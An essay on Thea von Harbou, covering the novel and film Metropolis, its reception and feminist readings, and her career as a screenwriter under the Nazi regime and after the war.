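The city's other machines seem more alive than she does. At every change of shift they roar for food, and thousands of identically dressed men march in, twelve abreast, as the previous shift drags itself out. Freder compares the machines to gods in temples and describes one sucking the brain from the man who watches it. Georgi tends the machine that drives the lifts, which is squat and resembles the elephant-headed god Ganesha. He recites to it a distorted Lord's Prayer in which it grinds the workers' bones into flour.

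Many of these gods are foreign. Von Harbou names Baal, Moloch, the Aztec Huitzilopochtli and the Hindu Durga (her translator's "Durgha"), and she calls the city's pleasure house Yoshiwara, after the brothel quarter of old Tokyo. As in *Das indische Grabmal*, she used Asian imagery when she wanted something both seductive and frightening. Christian images also appear among the machines, including the crosses of Golgotha, but the lovers find safety in the cathedral.

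Freder talks to an aircraft he has built as if it were his lover, and confesses to it that he now loves a girl as well. He says nothing on earth is as vengeful as "the jealousy of a machine which believes itself to be neglected". He calls machines "imperious mistresses" who notice at once when a man's thoughts wander.

Most of this is imagined by Fredersen's son Freder, an overwrought young man. The roar that sounds like the city's hunger is a shift signal, which Fredersen controls by pressing a blue metal plate on his desk. One night he does not press it, so as not to wake his son, and the city stays silent. Later Freder presses it himself to warn of danger.

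### The heart as mediator

The novel's motto is that "the mediator between brain and muscle must be the Heart". Maria explains it through the story of the Tower of Babel, in which a few friends dream of a tower reaching the sky and have to hire labourers to build it. The planners are the brain and the labourers are the hands. Because the labourers know nothing of the dream, "Babel" is a curse to them and a prayer to the planners, and the tower falls. Maria promises the workers a mediator who will speak for them to the brain, and asks them not to fight in the meantime.

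But the mediator would change little. Maria does not propose that the workers own anything, choose their ruler or even work shorter shifts. Freder is also an odd candidate, since he admits to Maria that he loves mankind only because she does. And if Fredersen wrecked the city so that his son could rescue it, he created the emergency that gives Freder his authority as mediator.

In the film's last scene, Freder joins the hands of his father and the foreman on the cathedral steps. According to the website's comparison, the novel has no such reconciliation. In the book, Maria asks Freder to be the mediator, and Fredersen goes to see his mother, who gives him a letter from Hel.

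The mother appears only in the novel. She lost the use of her legs after seeing one of her son's machines crush men, and he has moved her farmhouse and its walnut tree onto the roof of a skyscraper. She tells him that he wronged Rotwang and will reap what he has sown. This makes the novel's ending more personal, as a guilty man makes peace with his family while the settlement with the workers remains a promise. The film's handshake turned the same motto into a public agreement between capital and labour, the part reviewers attacked. Von Harbou wrote both versions, so she still bears some responsibility for the handshake.

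Lang was more interested in the dramatic role of objects. In *The Future of the Feature Film in Germany* (Lang, 1926), published as the shoot was ending, he predicted that "the thing" would matter as much as the human character in German drama. His example was the torch beam that hunts Maria through the catacombs like an animal's claws. Von Harbou has the same chase, with the light whipping Maria's shadow along in front of her. The two worked well together on a scene like that, whatever they each thought of the motto.

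In the 1960s, Lang told the director Peter Bogdanovich that the film's main thesis had been von Harbou's, but that he was at least half responsible because he had made it. He now thought it a fairy tale to say that the heart could mediate between hand and brain. He said his own interest had been in the machines.

### Money, reviews and politics

*Metropolis* cost about 5 million Reichsmarks, or $1.1 million at the time, according to Weimar Cinema. That was four times its budget and a European record. The trade paper *Licht-Bild-Bühne* predicted success in America but complained that the money could have paid for a dozen major films. After a premiere before 2,500 guests, the film moved to an 850-seat cinema, where it ran for four months with moderate success.

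Metropolis added to Ufa's existing financial problems, according to the timeline in Weimar Cinema's dossier on the film. The company had already turned to Paramount and MGM for a $4 million loan before the premiere, so the dossier's preface goes too far in blaming the film for bankrupting Ufa. Alfred Hugenberg, a right-wing industrialist and media owner, took over the company later in 1927.

The novel had its largest readership in Britain. The Readers Library, which sold cheap books in department stores, printed 100,000 copies in February 1927 and another 200,000 by November. Known copies of Scherl's original edition have printing numbers only up to 21,000, far below the figure for *Der Krieg und die Frauen*.

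Berlin's critics admired the technology but mostly disliked the story. Herbert Ihering wrote in the *Berliner Börsen-Courier* that a filmmaker needs a worldview to make a film about one. He blamed von Harbou's backward-looking imagination and called the tearful ending appalling. Willy Haas, her former co-writer, found the script a careful blend of Christianity, socialism and Nietzsche that would offend nobody. In *Der Film*, Max Feige thought that she had based her workers on those of the 1880s and overlooked democracy, though he found her characters believable. His colleague Hans-Walther Betz admired the whole film as a poem.

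Wells called the film "the silliest film" and recognised pieces of his own novel *The Sleeper Awakes* in it. His serious objection was economic. He argued that mass production needs customers, so a city of penniless slaves could not make Fredersen rich, and that efficient machinery replaces drudges instead of multiplying them. This is a good argument against the film as a forecast but a weaker one against the novel, where Fredersen knows that machines could do his clerks' work better. He keeps the clerks on partly to measure them against the machines, and dismisses his first secretary for making a mistake and flinching. Harbou was writing about a man who enjoys command and is not much troubled by waste.

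Twenty years later, in *From Caligari to Hitler* (1947), Kracauer gave a political reading, arguing that the handshake leaves the industrialist stronger because he now has the workers' hearts as well as their labour. He added that Goebbels could have written the appeal to the heart. Von Harbou's later NSDAP membership has made this reading hard to resist. The novel's plot also supports it, since Fredersen arranges the disaster that his son is to put right.

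But the motto did not sound particularly Nazi in 1927. The Communist reviewer in *Die Rote Fahne* compared Maria's preaching to a speech by Gustav Stresemann, the liberal foreign minister, and joked that the Social Democrats wanted to make Lang an honorary chairman. To a Communist, the motto was the ordinary language of class compromise, which several parties were using. Kracauer was right about whom the compromise would benefit, but he had less reason to treat the motto as a sign of where von Harbou, or Germany, was heading.

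### The cuts and the rediscovery

For the American release, Paramount had the playwright Channing Pollock shorten the film by more than 30 minutes and rewrite its intertitles. He removed Hel, partly because her name looked like "hell" and might make audiences snigger, as Randolph Bartlett explained in *The New York Times*. Without her, Rotwang seemed merely mad. A shortened version also replaced the original in Germany in August 1927.

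In 2008 a nearly complete copy of *Metropolis* turned up at the Museo del Cine in Buenos Aires. An Argentine distributor had bought a print in Berlin in 1927, and someone later copied it onto 16mm safety film. The worn copy supplied 25 missing minutes. A 149-minute restoration opened in Berlin in February 2010, with about five minutes still lost. *Weimar Cinema* finds that the film's treatment of technology has become newly relevant in an age of artificial intelligence.

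### Feminist readings

The literary scholar Andreas Huyssen made the best-known argument about the machine-woman in *The Vamp and the Machine* (1981). He observed that eighteenth-century builders made both male and female automata, but that once machines began to seem threatening, writers preferred to imagine them as women. He thought the film's machine-woman combines male fears of uncontrolled technology and uncontrolled female sexuality, and that burning her lets the men feel they have mastered both.

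Much in the novel supports his view. Von Harbou makes Freder's aircraft a jealous mistress and calls the roaring city "she". Human women also get little freedom. Freder sees in Maria "the austere countenance of the virgin, the sweet countenance of the mother", a phrase that von Harbou repeats often, and the false Maria has everything that this ideal leaves out. Haas noticed the pairing in 1927. He thought that the film's only deeper symbol was the virgin and the "unleashed hell of the senses" sharing one body, and that the film's author had not intended it.

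The idea of a machine out of control fits the novel less well. The machine-woman does what Fredersen wants, and the danger comes from the man giving the orders. Von Harbou also seems more aware of the male fantasy than Haas allowed. Rotwang, whom she presents as half mad, says that "every man-creator makes himself a woman" and boasts of having one as an obedient tool. That does not make the book feminist, since the good Maria is also a man's ideal and spends much of the story waiting for rescue. But the novel also includes Fredersen's mother, an angry old woman, neither saint nor temptress, who tells the ruler of the city that he is wrong. She is the only woman in the story whom no man had imagined for himself, and the film leaves her out.

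## Screenwriter in Nazi Germany and after the war

Before 1933 von Harbou campaigned openly against Paragraph 218 of the German criminal code, under which anyone who had, performed or helped with an abortion could go to prison. Reformers won a small victory in spring 1926, when a new law reduced the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour, according to *Kreuzzug des Weibes*, a note by German History in Documents and Images on an abortion film of that year. In 1928 von Harbou and her cousin Anne-Marie Durand-Wever, a doctor, founded a non-party women's league to reform the laws on sexual matters.

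At a mass rally in 1931, von Harbou called for the immediate repeal of Paragraph 218, Germany's abortion law. She said the long-term aim was better contraception, which would make the law unnecessary, but that it had to go at once because women no longer recognised it morally. Men had made the law, she argued, and no man could understand "the agony of a woman" carrying a child she knew she could not feed. She also argued that forcing women to have children kept them out of economic and political life. Her position was far from the self-sacrifice in her First World War books and closer to *M*, from the same year, in which a working mother cannot watch over her child.

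Von Harbou brought the subject to film with her script for *Das erste Recht des Kindes* ("The First Right of the Child", 1932), which Fritz Wendhausen directed. Lotte Bergmann, a typist who supports herself and her mother on 120 marks a month, becomes pregnant by a student who also has money troubles. According to Filmportal's summary, a woman gynaecologist refuses her an abortion, and Lotte cannot afford what other doctors charge. She tries to kill herself and barely survives. In her fever she dreams of the hopeless lives of unmarried mothers, but also of how good it can be to have a child, and she declares that every child has a right to be wanted and loved.

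The film is more cautious than the speech, since its heroine ends by embracing motherhood. The Deutsches Filminstitut finds that it supports "voluntary motherhood" and women's self-determination but takes no political position. Von Harbou seems to have made her case mainly through numbers and examples, touching briefly on hundreds of cases. A reviewer in the Berlin *Morgenpost* thought it was the dry statistics about the paragraph that moved viewers. Two earlier films, *Kreuzzug des Weibes* (1926) and *Cyankali* (1930), had shown abortion as deadly and the women who performed it illegally as incompetent or villainous, according to the *Cyankali* entry in German History in Documents and Images. Von Harbou's typist never gets as far as an operation, and is driven to despair by being refused an abortion and by the price of one.

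The censors passed the film for adults on 14 October 1932, and it opened in Berlin six days later. On 13 May 1933 the censorship appeal board banned it as an instrument of "the most infamous class struggle" and a danger to public health. *Das Testament des Dr. Mabuse* had been banned about six weeks earlier. The new government had therefore stopped two of von Harbou's films in its first four months, but she stayed and worked with it.

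### How a script reached the screen

Early in 1933 von Harbou became head of the association of German sound-film writers. *Harbou, Thea von*, an entry in the German provenance-research database Proveana, describes the association as official and brought into line with the regime. Many of her colleagues were losing their livelihoods. Ufa dismissed its Jewish employees that spring, and *Film in the National-Socialist State*, an essay on Filmportal, cites an estimate that more than 1,500 film-makers fled the country. In July the government set up the Reich Film Chamber, which everyone working in film had to join. Applicants who could not prove German descent or political loyalty had no chance of admission, as Loiperdinger explains in *Filmzensur und Selbstkontrolle* (2004).

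The state also changed how producers raised money. The Film Credit Bank, founded in June 1933, lent up to 70 per cent of a film's budget. It required a script ready to shoot, a cast list, an exact budget, a distribution contract and proof that everyone involved belonged to the compulsory trade bodies. According to Otto's *The Film Credit Bank* (2003), the bank helped finance 22 films in 1933 and 65 in 1935, or 70 per cent of production in 1935.

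The Film Law of 16 February 1934 created the post of Reich Film Dramaturg, a propaganda ministry official who read treatments and screenplays before shooting and had to prevent anything that contradicted "the spirit of the times". Submission later became officially voluntary, but *The 1934 Film Law* points out that state funding depended on it. The finished film then went to the censorship office in Berlin, which could award ratings such as "politically valuable". Cinemas showing a rated film paid less entertainment tax, or none. From June 1935 Goebbels could also ban a film that the office had already passed.

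Loiperdinger notes that the film industry had been asking for years for scripts to be checked in advance, because a ban on a finished film meant losing everything spent on it. Under the Nazi system, bans on German films were rare, with barely two dozen in twelve years. Most of the control came through script revisions, and von Harbou had been rewriting other people's scripts since the 1920s.

She also reworked films that had already failed. In 1934 the authorities banned Arthur Maria Rabenalt's *Ein Kind, ein Hund, ein Vagabund* after its premiere. After protests from abroad, the propaganda ministry agreed to a new version, and von Harbou made the changes.

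### Two films as director

In 1933 von Harbou also tried directing. Wolf-Ulrich Haentsch, whose unpublished thesis is the Deutsches Filminstitut's main source for these years, argues that she got the opportunity because the exodus of persecuted colleagues had left a shortage of capable film-makers. She therefore benefited from their persecution, whatever she thought of it.

Shooting for her first film began around Meersburg on Lake Constance on 12 October 1933. Walter Reimann wrote the script and helped to design the sets, and the cast included her first husband, Rudolf Klein-Rogge. In the film, a village simpleton worships Elisabeth, a girl who boards with the nuns of St. Veith, but the organist who teaches her keeps chasing him away. The simpleton shoots Elisabeth's father and throws suspicion on the organist. Elisabeth becomes a novice and arranges a stirring organ performance, which draws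 the simpleton as if by magic. He breaks through a railing and falls to his death.

The film went to the Berlin censorship office on 24 November under the title *Elisabeth, die weiße Schwester von St. Veith* ("Elisabeth, the White Sister of St. Veith"). The office banned it, objecting to its mixture of crime and religion and its portrayal of the police and the Catholic Church. A second examination on 12 December confirmed the ban. Von Harbou then wrote a furious letter to the film industry's professional body, questioning the experts' competence. On 20 December the appeal board lifted the ban on condition that the film be retitled *Elisabeth und der Narr* ("Elisabeth and the Fool"), but barred young people from seeing it. The film premiered in Berlin on 24 January 1934.

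Filmportal adds that the film had to be re-cut several times before its release. The two published lengths differ by 56 metres, or about two minutes, possibly because of those cuts. The new title no longer mentioned the nun, but Filmportal's *Elisabeth und der Narr* records that the film's Austrian distributors called it *Die Nonne von St. Veith* ("The Nun of St. Veith").

None of this was peculiar to Nazi censorship. The 1934 Film Law did not yet exist, and the 1920 law already allowed censors to ban a film for injuring religious feelings, as von Keitz explains in *Films before the Court* (2000). Ernst Seeger still headed the appeal board, as he had since 1924. The board's decision in von Harbou's favour also suggests the objections were to the film rather than to her.

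Critics called her first film a courageous attempt at directing but found the plot slow and contrived, "neither a proper crime story nor a chamber play". Her second film, *Hanneles Himmelfahrt* (1934), based on a dream play by Gerhart Hauptmann, failed with critics and audiences. The production company Aafa-Film then abandoned a third, *Karussell Berlin*. McGilligan says von Harbou did not enjoy directing, and she went back to writing full time.

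### Comedies and melodramas

Most of what von Harbou wrote under the Nazis was entertainment, like most of what German studios made. The film historian Karsten Witte counted 1,094 films from the period, of which 48 per cent were comedies, 27 per cent melodramas and 14 per cent propaganda. She wrote the comedy *Hurra! Ich bin Papa!* and adapted two Oscar Wilde plays, *An Ideal Husband* and *A Woman of No Importance*. She now almost always adapted plays and books instead of inventing stories.

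Haentsch found two kinds of heroine in these scripts. The women in the melodramas love, suffer and give things up. In *Mit den Augen einer Frau* (1942), the heroine finds and loses love three times, the last time to her own daughter. The women in the comedies are more independent, at least for a while. In *Versprich mir nichts* (1937), Luise Ullrich plays the wife of a gifted painter who has no confidence and no business sense. The wife sells his pictures as her own work, but by the end she has to give way. Von Harbou had told a rally in 1931 that the law shut women out of economic life, yet in these comedies a wife's career is only temporary.

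Goebbels called entertainment "politically significant, and even decisive for the war effort", so writing a comedy also served the regime, though much less directly than writing propaganda.

Even films on harmless subjects could be delayed or banned. The ministry held up *Via Mala* in 1942 because it was too gloomy. Shooting began in summer 1943, the ministry ordered a new ending after seeing the film in spring 1944, and the censors passed it at the beginning of March 1945. Goebbels banned it on 19 March, again because it was too gloomy, and it opened in East Berlin in 1948. The censors also withdrew *Mit den Augen einer Frau* soon after its release. The Deutsches Filminstitut suspects that they objected to its producer, the last independent company, rather than to the film. When the film returned to cinemas, a critic in *Der Sozialdemokrat* asked in April 1950 why such kitsch was still being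 shown.

### The state films

The Deutsches Filminstitut counts three of her credited scripts as propaganda or "state films". The authorities rated two of the films, *Der alte und der junge König* (1935) and *Der Herrscher* (1937), "politically and artistically especially valuable", and also rated the first educational. Emil Jannings, one of the country's biggest stars, played the old king in the first film and the title role in the second.

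*Der alte und der junge König* ("The Old and the Young King"), directed by Hans Steinhoff, is about Frederick William I of Prussia and his son, the future Frederick the Great. The prince prefers music to soldiering and plans to flee abroad with his friend Katte. The king has Katte executed, and the prince eventually accepts his father's idea of duty. Because the audience knows the prince will become a great ruler, the father's brutality looks like a necessary education. The lesson is that obedience to the state comes before friendship and private happiness.

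*Der Herrscher* ("The Ruler"), directed by Veit Harlan, is loosely based on a Hauptmann play. An ageing steel manufacturer wants to marry his young secretary, and his children try to have him declared unfit to manage his affairs. The play ends with his death, but in the film he defeats his children, disinherits them and leaves the steelworks to the nation, confident that a born leader will emerge among the workers. Unlike the industrialist in *Metropolis*, who needs a mediator, he is right from the start, and the people who question his authority are greedy or weak.

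*Annelie* (1941), directed by Josef von Baky, was meant for women at home during the war. Luise Ullrich, who played the picture-selling wife in *Versprich mir nichts*, plays a woman who lives for her family and bears the loss of its men bravely. The Deutsches Filminstitut compares the film to von Harbou's writing from the First World War. The resemblance is close, as more than 25 years later she was again teaching women to accept the deaths of husbands and sons.

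She also did uncredited work on propaganda films. Keiner's 2021 volume and the Filminstitut both name *Ohm Krüger* (1941), an anti-British film about the Boer War, and *Kolberg* (1945), about a Prussian town that refuses to surrender to Napoleon. *Kolberg* was an expensive colour production that used whole army units as extras while the government was drafting men up to 60. It opened on 30 January 1945. Keiner adds *Das Leben geht weiter* ("Life Goes On"), which was only about 60 per cent shot when Germany surrendered.

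Haentsch estimates that von Harbou worked on about a third more films than her credits show, relying on a Reich Film Chamber index card that lists her income from 1940 to 1943. The card is good evidence for films of those years, including *Ohm Krüger*, and for any early payment for *Kolberg*. It does not cover the uncredited jobs he dates to 1934 and 1937, and a payment does not show how much of a script she wrote. Not all of the uncredited work was propaganda, since his list includes Helmut Käutner's comedy *Kleider machen Leute* (1940).

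The work paid von Harbou 134,500 Reichsmarks in 1939, roughly sixty times the average German wage. Ufa also paid for two secretaries and an office assistant, and she could use a chauffeured car for private as well as professional trips. Keiner reports that these privileges shrank only as the war went on. From spring 1943 she had one secretary and could use the car only for appointments at Ufa.

### Joining the NSDAP

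Reference works give different dates for when von Harbou joined the Nazi Party (NSDAP). SF Encyclopedia's *von Harbou, Thea* gives 1932 and says that Lang divorced her afterwards, while other accounts imply 1933. The Deutsches Filminstitut and Filmportal both give 1940. Proveana is the most exact, stating that she applied on 8 January 1940 and was admitted on 1 April 1940 with membership number 8,015,334.

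Von Harbou almost certainly joined the Nazi Party in 1940. Proveana took its details of her membership from an online encyclopedia, so they are not independent proof, but her membership number fits the date. Another member, Carl Dornes, joined on 1 January 1940 with the number 7,810,988, according to Proveana's *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei*. A third, who joined on the same day as von Harbou, had the number 7,970,632. People admitted in May 1933 had numbers in the low millions. The 1932 story also gets the order of events in the marriage wrong, because the couple had already separated in October 1931.

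According to McGilligan, von Harbou said after the war that she had joined the Nazi Party only to continue her husband's work helping Indians in Germany. Her husband, Ayi Tendulkar, was an Indian journalist and doctoral student. She lived with him for most of the 1930s and married him secretly, because the regime would not have let a woman of her prominence marry an Indian. He had to leave Germany when war broke out in 1939, and she applied to join the party about four months later.

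Her explanation therefore fits the dates fairly well. Indians were British subjects and so became enemy nationals in September 1939, and a friend with a party card could have helped them. Her interest in India also outlasted the regime, since she later sat on the board of a German-Asian society. But she gave this account when she had good reason to play down her membership, and it could explain only her party membership. By January 1940 she had already headed the writers' association and written two of the regime's most honoured films.

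Career interest explains her films better than it explains her party membership. Film work did not require membership, and she had earned 134,500 Reichsmarks the year before she joined. Wagner thinks new professional opportunities may have tempted her in the early 1930s, as they did the director Leni Riefenstahl, but considers her motives "shrouded". The end of her partnership with Lang may have made those opportunities more attractive.

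Harbou's nationalism predated both her film career and the relationship. In Keiner's volume, an interview with the writer Felix Lützkendorf is titled "She was a conservative and German nationalist!" In another interview, Michaela Sarma calls Germany Harbou's great love. Such testimony needs some caution. *Goebbels, the "Minister of Film"*, another Filmportal essay, observes that film people who had worked under the Nazis liked to excuse themselves after the war by describing an all-powerful minister. Calling a colleague a conservative patriot could serve a similar purpose, but in Harbou's case the description matches what she had published since 1913.

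Engbring-Romang's foreword to the same book describes her as politically naive, opportunistic and unwilling to admit mistakes, but also humane. He calls her a supporter of National Socialism but notes that she employed a Jewish secretary until shortly before the war. The charge of opportunism seems fair, but naivety is harder to accept in someone who revised scripts to satisfy the propaganda ministry and knew from her own marriage what the regime's racial policy meant. Her nationalism and professional advantage probably explain most of her work for the regime, while the wish to help Indians may well have led her to apply for the card.

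### Internment and the last films

British forces interned von Harbou at Staumühle, in north-western Germany, from July to October 1945, and she directed a performance of *Faust* in the camp. According to McGilligan, she claimed that her direct work for the Nazi government had consisted of volunteer welding, making hearing aids and giving emergency medical care, and she had received a medal for saving people in two air raids. Her account of this work leaves out *Annelie* and the other state films.

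The Allies also banned her from her profession. She cleared rubble in 1945 and 1946, worked on building sites and then took a job in a factory. Neither Filmportal nor the Deutsches Filminstitut reports a denazification ruling or gives an end date for the ban, but by the end of the 1940s she was writing for the cinema again.

Von Harbou returned to film work by writing German dubbing scripts for British productions at the company Deutsche London Film. These productions included Carol Reed's *The Third Man*, *The Thief of Bagdad* and Alexander Korda's *An Ideal Husband*, based on a play she had already adapted in the 1930s. In 1949 she also published a book called *Der Dieb von Bagdad*, so she was apparently still using the same story for both a script and a book.

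Von Harbou then worked on three original productions. *Es kommt ein Tag* ("A Day Will Come", 1950) was an anti-war film, a surprising credit for the author of *Der Krieg und die Frauen*. *Dr. Holl* (1951) was about a physician, and *Dein Herz ist meine Heimat* (1953) was a sentimental film with a regional setting. Filmportal considers the three representative of West German cinema at the time. She had always been quick to see what the industry wanted, so the anti-war film may not reflect a change in her views.

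She also returned to serial novels. The *Berliner Morgenpost* printed *Der Fernfahrer und der Teufel* ("The Lorry Driver and the Devil") in 1952, and that year she also wrote *Gartenstraße 64*, about a house in post-war Berlin and its residents. She lectured at the Free University of Berlin and served on the board of an association of film professionals. High blood pressure, migraines and nerve pain often kept her in bed, where she went on writing or dictating.

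On 26 June 1954, von Harbou briefly introduced a revival of *Der müde Tod*, which she had written with Lang more than thirty years before, at the Delphi-Palast in Berlin. As she left the cinema, she fell and suffered internal injuries. She died on 1 July, aged 65. The Deutsches Filminstitut attributes her death to a stroke, while Wagner attributes it to internal bleeding.
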